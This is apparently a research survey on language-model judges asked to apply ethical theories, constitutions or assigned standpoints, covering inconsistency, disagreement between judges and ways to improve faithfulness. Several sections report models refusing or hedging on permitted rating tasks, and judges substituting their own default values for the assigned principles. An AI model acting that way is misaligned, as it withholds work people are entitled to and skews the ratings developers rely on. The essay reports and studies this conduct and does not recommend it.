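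Many of these cases needn't be inconsistent. One wording of the dementia scenario presents the lie as breaking a universal duty, while another presents telling the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", so the models are judging lying in the first and telling the truth in the second. In one utilitarian wording of a library funding scenario, money for small rural branches would do the most good, while in another, spreading money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should answer these differently because the facts have changed. The prompts also never name the theory or tell the model to follow it, so a model that mixes duties with consequences hasn't disobeyed an instruction.

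*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives better evidence about rewording, though it didn't assign the models an ethical theory. Four models judged 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 percent that changed when the models repeated the same task. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. Changing the instructions had a larger effect, with only 67.6 percent of verdicts matching across structured prompts that arranged the same task differently.

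Telling a judge to follow one ethical theory might make its verdicts more consistent. For example, changing the narrator doesn't alter an act's consequences, so it shouldn't affect a utilitarian's verdict. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with the same facts and naming the theory the judge should follow.

### What is right and what people do

Ethical theories concern what people ought to do, so a judge applying one must separate that from what people usually do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on 1,296 prompts in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Depending on the prompt, the model answers whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would.

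On average, the models judged reporting to be right more than 90 percent of the time, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was close to them. For example, when the burglar was a best friend, o3-mini judged that reporting was right but predicted that people wouldn't do it, citing loyalty. The models' own decisions followed their judgments of what was right.

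The models clearly separate the two questions, but their predictions about people may not be accurate. Four annotators labelled 80 cases, and their answers correlated strongly with the predictions. But the paper describes their task as deciding whether someone should report each case, which is a question about morals rather than behaviour.

A developer should therefore ask a judge what deontology requires rather than what people who believe in duties tend to do. The models also mostly treated loyalty as something that stops people from doing the right thing, which may be their default. The researchers note that in some traditions, duties depend on relationships and roles. A judge told to apply such a tradition would have to count loyalty as a moral reason for staying silent. The experiment didn't assign any tradition, so it can't show whether the models would do this.

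### From verdicts to ratings

Suppose a judge can resolve Timmy's dilemma as a utilitarian would, concluding that he should fix the bug because the risk to millions of customers outweighs the wedding. It then has to rate two answers that both recommend fixing the bug. The first compares the harm to customers with the harm to his friend, while the second appeals to a professional's duty, whatever the consequences. Because both answers reach the same verdict, the judge has to recognise that the second relies on a different theory in order to choose between them.

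A third answer might weigh the consequences carefully but underestimate the risk and conclude that Timmy should go to the wedding. The developer has to say whether ratings should reward the reasoning or the conclusion, because that determines whether this answer is better than the second. A strictly utilitarian judge might rate an answer by its effect on the reader. If talk of duty is more likely to persuade Timmy, that judge should prefer the second answer, although its reasoning isn't utilitarian.

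Researchers in this area have mostly not left these decisions to the judge. In *MoReBench*, experts had already turned each theory into criteria, and the judge only decided whether an answer met them. On scenarios without an assigned theory, the judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly credited criteria, was at least 76 out of 100 against an expert's labels. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a judge that labels whether answers agree with a theory, but the judge's prompt states which answer to each question fits the theory. As with the religious benchmarks, good results in either case would show that a judge can use an answer key.

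Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the full task in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, although their raters were people. Three philosophy specialists wrote a checklist of four or five items for each theory. They used the checklists to rate proposals for a way out of various dilemmas, with these average scores out of 100:

| Author of the proposals | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
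|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 88.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 85.0 | 89.1 |

GPT-5 came first and people came last under every theory. A judge that ignored the theory and rewarded clear, well-organised proposals could have produced almost the same order, so a test of fidelity would again need contested pairs.

The same study suggests that such a judge could favour answers written by models. Fifteen models chose between a dilemma's two original options and two added alternatives. They picked an alternative 41 percent of the time when people had written the alternatives and 82 percent of the time when GPT-5 had. Human participants did so 60 and 62 percent of the time, respectively. The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not fully explain the models' preference. But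 if models do favour writing like their own, a judge could resolve every dilemma as a utilitarian would and still rate an answer higher because a model wrote it.

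## Different judges given the same constitution

A judge given a constitution still has to decide how its principles apply to each pair of responses, even though written principles look more exact than a label such as "Catholic" or "utilitarian". If two judges apply the principles differently, the ratings depend on the choice of judge as well as on the text.

### Why a list of principles doesn't settle the verdict

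Suppose a constitution contains two principles: respect freedom of religion, and give factually reliable information. A parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum that prepares the children for college but leaves out evolution and climate change, which conflict with the family's beliefs. Answer A is a detailed curriculum without those topics. Answer B includes them and explains why colleges expect them.

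The judge first has to decide whether the principle about religion applies, and whether it protects only the parents or the children too. It also has to decide what "factually reliable" means, because answer A omits two central theories even though everything in it may be true. If it concludes that freedom of religion favours A and reliability favours B, it has to decide which principle takes priority, because the constitution doesn't rank them.

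Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, offer a test for such cases. Give each principle a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and count +1 if the principle favours A and −1 if it favours B:

A's lead = (weight of religious freedom × 1) + (weight of reliability × −1)

A leads by 0.4 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and B leads by 0.4 if the weights are reversed. A verdict follows from a constitution only if the same answer leads under every weighting the constitution allows. This one allows both, so neither verdict follows from it.

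### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much depends on the judge. They worked backwards from people's choices between pairs of responses, looking for a constitution that would reproduce them. They divide the work into three roles:

- The **discoverer** is a model that looks at the choices and proposes principles that might explain them.
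- The **annotator** is a model that applies each principle separately to each pair, voting for A, B or "not applicable".
- The **executor** turns the constitution into one verdict per pair. It can be a judge that reads all the principles together, or a fixed rule such as a majority vote of the annotator's votes.

Clifford and colleagues argue that any result belongs to a constitution-executor system and not to the constitution alone. (The judge in the original constitutional AI method largely avoided this step by applying one principle at a time, which left the reward model to average out the conflicts.)

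They ran the procedure with six models on three datasets, using constitutions of 30 principles:

| Agreement between | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A judge and a majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models' votes on a principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| One model's votes on a principle in repeated runs | 80.5% | – |

A judge and a majority vote over the same principles agree on fewer than three quarters of pairs. Guessing would produce about 50 percent agreement because there are only two possible verdicts.

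Part of that difference comes from the setup rather than from how the judge weighs the principles. The judge's prompt included the user's question, while the annotator's contained only the two responses. When the votes tied, the majority rule picked response A. Ties may have been common because many of the original principles, such as one about using more specific hashtags, seldom applied.

The judge matched people's choices 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge may have done better by drawing on its own background preferences, in which case part of its accuracy did not come from the constitution.

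### Why the comparison is with the same model

Different models' votes on the same principle agreed about 73 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each model, since a model's votes matched across repeated runs only 80.5 percent of the time. This is surprisingly low, because Clifford and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. Two models that interpreted every principle identically but were equally inconsistent would also agree about 80.5 percent of the time, so only the gap of about 8 points between that figure and 73 percent is evidence of different interpretations.

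A simple calculation uses that gap to estimate how often two models read a case differently. Suppose each model has a settled reading of every case and departs from it at random, with the same probability every time. Two models would then agree 80.5 percent of the time on cases they read the same way and 19.5 percent of the time, by chance, on cases they read in opposite ways. Overall agreement of 72.2 percent would mean that their readings are opposed in about 14 percent of cases. This estimate is rough because models probably depart from their settled readings more often in close cases.

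Weaker models account for much of the gap. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one another 78 to 80 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the other models only 65 to 67 percent of the time. On average, models agreed with themselves 80.5 percent of the time. If each of the stronger models agrees with itself more often than that, they might still interpret some principles differently.

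*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its judges agreed with themselves 86 percent of the time and with each other 76 percent of the time.

### Judges applying developers' own rules

Most of the principles that Clifford and colleagues recovered concern style and quality, such as using bullet points. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. Five open models judged whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

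Unanimity among five models is a demanding standard. If each model independently departed from a common reading 13 percent of the time, at least one would dissent in half the cases, even though any two would agree 77 percent of the time. Many of the rules also had little to do with the conversations. One of the two most disputed rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Two models with the same values could disagree about whether a soup recipe does that.

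The same study found tendencies that noise can't explain. The researchers told the models to read each rule broadly or narrowly, and looked at cases where the choice of reading changed the verdict. Without instructions on how to read the rules, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but most of them read the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used requests that force a choice between two values. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked 5,000 responses against the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48 percent of them, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found problems with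 about 36 percent.

The homeschooling request comes from this study, in which an OpenAI model supplied a curriculum without the two topics. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. But Claude accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans, which o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

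Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they examined to different interpretations rather than oversights. The judges' stated reasons support this, but a coherent reason doesn't show that a judge would reach the same verdict if run again.

### Refined principles

If vague wording causes disagreement, better wording should reduce it. Clifford and colleagues discarded principles that rarely applied or often gave the wrong answer. They then showed the discoverer cases where a principle had failed and asked for a rewrite. One refined principle favours concrete details unless the user asks for brevity, so it specifies which consideration takes priority.

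Refining the principles raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote from 73 to 78 percent, and cut the judge's lead in accuracy from 3.8 points to 0.9. The refined principles also tended to apply to more pairs, so part of the improvement may come from fewer ties. Agreement between models hardly changed, and the models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied, perhaps because an exception is one more thing to interpret.

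Rewriting a rule can also produce agreement by making the rule less demanding. In one study, He and colleagues started with the rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule says that a response must not "promote or condone" them. The change cut their measure of disagreement by about 90 percent when one model applied the rule using 12 different methods of interpretation. A response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. Most of the study's human reviewers nevertheless saw no substantial change in meaning.

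More agreement between judges doesn't necessarily make them more faithful. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The procedure used no human ratings, so nothing in it favoured the interpretation people would have chosen. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing principles with human decisions on varied cases, which would supply some of the missing information about how people interpret them.

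### Which principle wins

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of discretion from law, where judges have some freedom to decide cases the rules leave open. They sort pairs of responses into three kinds: consensus, where every principle that favours a response favours the same one; conflict, where at least two principles favour different responses; and indifference, where no principle favours either response. Using 21 principles, they found conflicts in 15 to 20 percent of pairs in two datasets of safety ratings.

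They describe a rater's discretion with four measures:

- **Arbitrariness** is how often the rater goes against a consensus.
- **Supremacy** is how often the rater sides with one principle when it conflicts with another.
- **Priority** is a weight for each principle, fitted to the supremacy figures with the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model.
- **Discrepancy** is the share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings would score about 50 percent.

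The table shows each model's discrepancy with the human annotators:

| Rater | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B reward model, trained on the annotators' choices | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

In the harmlessness data, human annotators gave the highest priority to avoiding racism and sexism and to rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories. The three prompted models mostly put support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views at the top. Models from three companies are unlikely to share these priorities by chance, so the priorities look like default values.

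However, Buyl and colleagues asked the models which response was better without giving them the principles. Their results show which principles fit the choices a model makes without instructions to follow them, not how it resolves conflicts in a constitution it has been told to apply. The human annotators hadn't worked from these 21 principles either, so their arbitrariness of 14 to 29 percent doesn't show that they disobeyed any. GPT-4o also decided which response each principle favoured, which helps explain why its own arbitrariness was below 1 percent.

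### Weighted criteria

A developer can settle conflicts between principles in advance by giving each one an explicit weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) splits Claude's current constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A model scores a response on each criterion, and the response's total score is the weighted sum. The experiments used the 89 criteria most relevant to their prompts.

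To find starting weights, the researchers had three models rank responses according to the constitution, then fitted the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. These weights show how each model balanced the different parts of the same document. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but only GPT-OSS 20B had a negative fitted weight on it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's weight may partly reflect something that accompanies sycophancy, such as a friendly tone, but a developer can at least see the weight and change it.

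Weights determine which criterion takes priority, but the model still has to judge the response on each criterion, such as whether it is sycophantic. Pan and colleagues show how much this scoring can matter, using human raters who had scored responses on several criteria and also given an overall preference. Under a fixed rule, a response won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6 percent of cases when applied to that rater's own scores, and in 28.8 percent when applied to the average of other raters' scores for the same responses.

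### What fills the gap

When judges consistently disagree, the constitution's text alone doesn't determine the rating, so a developer who knows the constitution but not the judge can't predict it. Some disagreements may be mistakes, but where the text doesn't address the issue, neither judge has been unfaithful to it. One of them may still have departed from what the drafters wanted.

Disagreement between judges doesn't prove that they fall back on their default values where the constitution is unclear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a model to decide a borderline case imposes the model's own values while making the verdict appear to follow from the rubric. That is plausible, but Pan and colleagues found a case where models fell back on something other than their own values. They gave six open models a list showing which of two responses was better on each of five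 criteria. The prompt told the models to withhold a verdict when the criteria conflicted and banned majority voting.

The models handled every clear case correctly but picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the cases where the criteria conflicted. Only about a quarter of these picks stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, and all 577 of those favoured the response that won on more criteria. The models were counting criteria, which requires no view about what matters. Models with reasoning turned on almost never picked a winner in these cases. But when GPT-6.1-sol read actual responses with a rubric that didn't say how to settle conflicts, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8 percent of cases.

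An experiment to separate the explanations would start with pairs on which people confirm that a constitution's principles conflict. Each judge would rate every pair several times, in both orders, with and without the constitution. The researchers would then compare judges whose default verdicts are stable but opposed. They would also retrain a copy of one judge to have the opposite defaults, without mentioning the constitution. The explanations predict different results:

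| What fills the gap | One judge, repeated runs | Two judges with opposite defaults | Judge retrained to opposite defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Verdicts vary | Disagree about half the time | No consistent change |
| A shared habit, such as counting principles | Verdicts are stable | Agree | No change |
| Ambiguous wording, read differently for reasons unrelated to values | Verdicts are stable | Disagree no more than judges with the same defaults | No change |
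| Default values | Verdicts are stable | Disagree, each following its own default | Verdicts reverse |

Buyl and colleagues measured priorities without a constitution and Gaebler and colleagues measured them with one, but none of these studies combines the measurements in this way.

The researchers could then test each judge with two versions of the constitution, one with an added sentence that religious freedom outweighs reliability and one with the reverse. If a judge follows both versions, it was using its defaults only because the constitution didn't rank the two values, and the developer can fix that by adding the ranking. If it follows only the version that matches its defaults, the problem is default drift, and clearer drafting won't fix it.

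## When models refuse or hedge

When two judges interpret a constitution differently, a developer can at least compare their verdicts. But a judge may also decline to rate from an assigned standpoint, or give a rating that avoids taking it. Most evidence of this comes from models answering questions or writing text, with only a little from models acting as judges.

### Forms of refusal

Suppose a developer asks a judge to compare two answers on behalf of a conservative evangelical Christian. The question is whether a couple should live together before marriage. Answer A advises them to marry first, and answer B advises them to do whatever suits them both. The judge can avoid the task in several ways:

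| Form | Judge's output | What the developer's software records |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | "I can't speak for evangelical Christians." | A missing item |
| Tie | "Both answers have merit." | No preference |
| Middle score | 5 out of 10 for each answer | Two ordinary scores |
| Lecture before the rating | A paragraph on how much evangelicals differ, then "A" | A, or a missing item if the lecture uses up the output limit |
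| Softened view | A wins by one point because it "encourages communication" | A slight preference for A |

A judge model's refusal is reliably visible only when the model explicitly declines to give a verdict. If it hedges with a tie or a middle score instead, the result looks the same as a considered judgment that the answers are equally good.

### Refusals by assigned standpoint

In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues counted refusals in rating tasks. They asked 16 small and medium-sized open models how people with 15 different identities, such as "a Muslim person", would label a text. On average, the models refused 14.7 percent of the prompts about offensiveness and 5.6 percent of those about politeness. On a logic task, where the identity should make no difference, they refused 1.4 percent.

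Refusal rates varied widely between models. Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the offensiveness prompts, while Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. Later Llama and Qwen models refused less often than earlier ones, but Gemma 2 refused more often than the first Gemma. For some models, the persona caused nearly all the refusals. With a persona, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17 percent of the offensiveness prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 13 percent, but both refused almost none without one.

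Across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7 percent for a Black persona, 12.3 percent for a White one, 8.3 percent for a Muslim one, 5.6 percent for a Christian one and 4.3 percent for a male one. The high rate for the White persona suggests the models were reacting to any mention of race. If a developer discarded the refusals, the Black persona would lose more than three times as many ratings as the male one.

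These refusal counts are approximate. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with any of a list of phrases, including "No,". Some prompts were yes-or-no questions, such as "Would a Muslim person classify...?", so a few of the counted refusals may be ordinary answers.

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that most personas lowered refusal rates in Qwen and Ernie, while the effect in DeepSeek depended on the persona. In Qwen, ancient-dictator personas lowered refusal rates the most.

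### How retries and exclusions hide refusals

In many studies, researchers resubmit refused prompts or exclude them. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) resubmitted a prompt up to five times if a model refused or gave no readable rating, and excluded it if all six attempts failed. They also published the refusal rates from before the retries. Their models answered survey questions about contentious political issues after reading a short biography of the user, which could include the user's politics. The models weren't judging responses or playing a role, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

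The table shows how often three models refused on the first attempt:

| Model | All biographies | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5.4 percent of the time and GPT-6 Luna 2.4 percent, with little difference between biographies. For some models, refusals depended more on the topic than on the user. Claude Haiku refused 72 percent of the questions about abortion but 2.5 percent of those about the war in Ukraine.

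Gemini had a low refusal rate, but even after the retries, 41 percent of its biography prompts had no usable rating, mostly because it wrote an overview of the issue without choosing a point on the scale. Allowing longer replies didn't help. Ratings were missing for 47 percent of prompts with conservative users and 37 percent with liberal ones, and the researchers dropped Gemini from this part of the analysis. Claude Haiku refused more than three times as often as Gemini on the first attempt but ended with only about 12 percent of its ratings missing.

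Retrying can hide how often a judge refuses. If a judge has a 60 percent chance of refusing on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of six refusals in a row is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent, so the final data would be about 95 percent complete. Claude Haiku's refusals weren't independent, since a 17.9 percent chance of refusal on each attempt would have left almost nothing missing. It kept refusing particular questions, so the remaining ratings overrepresented the questions it was less likely to refuse.

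Answers from retrying may also differ from the rest. Claude Haiku's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.62 points on the five-point scale, but by only 0.47 points among the retried answers. The retried questions were probably more contentious, which could partly explain the smaller gap. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared only questions that Haiku had answered for both kinds of user, the gap was 0.58 points, so the missing answers didn't much affect their main finding.

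Exclusion rules can be very permissive. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) dropped simulated answers that matched none of the options and kept any question with at least 10 percent valid answers. Excluding whole questions tends to remove the most divisive ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) left out of its main analysis every question that at least one model refused completely. Two of the excluded questions, one on where respondents stood between left and right and one on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, were also the two that human respondents most often declined to answer. A study of judges that followed the same rule would lose many of its contested pairs.

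Keeping the refusals doesn't help if another model then scores them as good answers. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), models wrote about everyday situations involving an American or a North Korean with a history of mental illness. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Four judges then assessed whether each response showed bias. Two flagged almost everything, while the other two flagged only 14 and 2 percent of the refusals. Including the refusals therefore made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased.

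In a second set of responses, the filter initially missed 20 refusals because their "can't" had a curly apostrophe. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates separately for each group, with another category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

### Measuring softened answers

Counting refusals does not detect a model that accepts the role and then weakens it. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measured how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. They began with up to 10,000 short texts for each of 32 values, such as benevolence (concern for the people one is close to). Language models compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into intensities from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it).

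To score a new response, a judge ranks it among five of these texts, and repeats this with two more sets. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to longer rankings, gives the probability of each ranking:

P(ranking) = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + … + e^θ₆) × e^θ₂ / (e^θ₂ + … + e^θ₆) × …

Here θ₁ is the intensity of the text in first place, θ₂ that of the text in second place, and so on. The intensities of the five reference texts are fixed, so the response gets the intensity that makes the three observed rankings most probable. Ranking is more consistent across models than direct scoring. For the same texts, scores changed sign between models 48 percent of the time when the models scored directly and 29 percent when they ranked.

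Kim and colleagues then had ten models write short replies as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. They describe three levels of steerability:

- **Weak:** Claude-4 Sonnet and Phi-4
- **Moderate:** Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral-3.1
- **Strong:** Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4

Claude-4 and Phi-4 responded least to instructions to reject a value. Even when the prompt described someone who strongly rejects benevolence or universalism (concern for all people), their replies stayed close to the ones they wrote with no instruction. A model that supports benevolence by default starts far from the bottom of the scale, so a lack of room to move down doesn't explain the small change.

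This is a writing task, so the results may not carry over to rating, and the models date from 2025.

### Resistance and inability

Claude-4 and Phi-4 have similar intensity scores for different reasons. In one example, the prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, and asked whether this person would give money to charity or spend it on a luxury. Claude-4 declined the role, saying it "could normalize harmful attitudes toward loved ones". Phi-4 answered, but proposed dividing the money between the two. Claude-4's refusal rate also rose by more than 20 percent on benevolence and universalism, while Phi-4's stayed among the lowest.

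The intensity score can't distinguish a refusal from an answer that ignored the instruction. Claude-4's refusal expresses concern for loved ones, so a judge ranking texts by benevolence would probably place both fairly high.

Phi-4 could describe a selfish choice when the prompt presented it as a love of pleasure. Its answer was that someone who strongly values pleasure would keep the luxury. This casts doubt on whether its compromise reflects inability, as it appears to. Qwen3's answer seems more confused. In it, the person who rejects loved ones' well-being gives the money to charity, on the grounds that this would go against the loved ones' interests.

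Models sometimes fail to adopt a viewpoint because of how the instruction is worded. When researchers asked models to reply as someone who rejects conformity, the replies still favoured conformity, with an average intensity of 4.7. When the researchers instead named two components of conformity, one about rules and the other about relations with other people, the average fell to −1.7. The models could write nonconformist replies, but didn't when the prompt used the broader value.

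A developer can test a judge in a similar way by requiring a choice between two responses and checking the verdicts on contested pairs. If a judge that had been refusing now chooses correctly, it was refusing despite being able to apply the standpoint. If its choices are no better than chance, or follow its default values, it may lack knowledge of what the standpoint implies. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that models refused much less when the prompt required them to choose one of the listed labels. They didn't check whether those labels matched the ratings of the people named, so the result doesn't show that the models answered faithfully.

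### Even-handedness as a training goal

AI companies have reasons to discourage their models from taking political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company rewards in training, including discussing controversial topics "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". In a 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic said it still trains for balance and tests for it before every launch.

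The company's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach a political topic from opposite sides, such as two essays on Democratic and Republican health policy. A Claude model grades the responses for equal quality, for acknowledging the other side and for refusal:

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
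| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with about 500 questions. It penalises unjustified refusals, which were rare, and political opinions that the model presents as its own, which were among the most common problems.

Both tests use open-ended answers, so their low refusal rates don't show that the models would be willing to rate answers from a partisan standpoint. Acknowledging the other side is often a virtue in an essay, but a judge rating on behalf of a conservative has to say which answer the conservative would prefer, however good the case for the other one. Training against taking sides might make a judge more reluctant to do this, but neither company tested it.

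Some benchmarks reward refusal. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) asked models to explain why they believed each side of a controversy, and gave high scores to models that kept the same view in both answers. Refusing both requests earned full marks, and refusing one earned half. Claude Haiku 3.5 came first with 68.8 out of 100, although it refused 30 percent of requests. The scoring formula implies that it averaged about 71 on the pairs in which it refused neither request, so the refusals don't explain its lead. But the benchmark rewards keeping one view whatever the prompt asks for, which is how default drift appears in a judge with an assigned standpoint.

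### Predicting and endorsing

The case for allowing refusal is strongest when the assigned persona is cruel or bigoted. A developer may reasonably not want its model to write persuasively in that voice, since a persona can be a pretext for obtaining harmful text. Refusing can also be more honest than inventing the views of a group the model has little information about.

A rating on a group's behalf is usually a prediction of what its members would prefer, not a statement of the model's own view, and it can be right or wrong. A pollster can report that most of a party's voters oppose a law without opposing it. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, and lets developers who build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values. Refusing to say how offensive a Black reader would find a comment protects nobody and leaves that reader's view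 out of the data. Asking for a prediction doesn't always prevent refusals, since models also refused when Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used prompts in the third person.

The distinction between predicting a preference and endorsing it disappears when the rating becomes a training signal. Suppose a father asks how to treat a son who has left the family's religion, and a judge correctly predicts that members of a strict sect would prefer the answer that tells him to cut off contact. That prediction is useful in a survey of the sect's views. But when the same rating is used as AI feedback, the label doesn't record whose preference it was, so the assistant learns to give the advice in its own voice to other parents.

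A developer can preserve part of the distinction by recording the standpoint with each label and training the assistant to follow that standpoint only for users who choose it. This protects users who don't share the sect's views, but not the son, who never chose the standpoint and is harmed by the advice. Similarly, in content moderation, a prediction that a group would find a post hateful can lead to the post's removal.

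The judge rarely has information about how a developer will use its ratings, so the developer has to decide which standpoints are acceptable for training. If the judge objects, an open refusal is more useful than a hedge because the developer can count it, ask people from the group to rate the item instead, or decide that the item shouldn't be in the training data.

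## Techniques for more faithful judging

Many judges accept an assigned standpoint but apply it badly. Guidance for each case, more precise principles and written reasoning can help. Other techniques give the judge better information about the person whose values it is applying, take the final choice away from it, let it skip uncertain cases, or retrain it.

### Stated values in place of labels

Identity labels can lead to guesswork and caricature, so *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a short list of values inferred from each person's own ratings.

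One language model reads some of a rater's earlier ratings and writes the list, with entries such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A second model, Gemma 2 9B, reads the list and predicts how the rater will respond to a new item. The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. For comparison, they trained copies that saw nothing about the rater, all the recorded demographics, or the earlier ratings themselves. The table shows how often each version predicted the response correctly:

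| Task | No information | Demographics | Value profile | Earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American opinion survey | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Toxic conversations | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |

On hate speech and toxicity, demographics hardly helped, while value profiles added about 4 points. Demographics did slightly better than profiles on the opinion survey, but only because they included facts such as political ideology, which alone gave 59.2 percent. The characteristics the researchers classed as identity gave only 53.3 percent.

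On toxicity, the profiles may work largely by conveying how strict each rater is rather than what the rater values. When the researchers sorted all the raters into two groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile, accuracy was 75.6 percent, almost the same as with individual profiles. The two shared profiles differ mainly in how readily a rater calls a conversation toxic. Grouping worked less well on hate speech, where two groups gave no improvement and eight groups gave only 73.1 percent accuracy.

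The trained model's judgments change with the content of the profile. In one example, the question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. The model gave "moral" a probability of 92 percent with a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94 percent with one that put the collective good first. The direction of this change makes sense, but its size could mean the model is caricaturing the values, because many people who care about the collective good wouldn't condemn someone for refusing a vaccine.

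A short profile drawn from similar ratings gives a judge less irrelevant material to search than the 200 statements in EVALUESTEER, and the person it describes can read and correct it. But the benefit depends on the profile's quality. On toxicity, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions, while those from two smaller models made predictions slightly worse than providing no information. The model making the predictions had also trained on many ratings from the same task, so a judge that is only given a profile in its prompt may gain less.

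### Examples of past judgments

A person's earlier ratings gave the best predictions on all three tasks, and a judge can use them without training. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He and colleagues gave the judge up to eight of a person's past comparisons. This addresses default drift by showing the judge where the person's preferences differ from its own.

The 32 annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses while the software logged their clicks and reading times. They then watched a replay of their screen and explained their choices aloud. The judge drew its examples from 40 of a person's comparisons and had to predict the other 60. It first decided whether the person would have a preference at all, and then which response they would prefer. These are the averages for four models with one to eight examples:

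| Information about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
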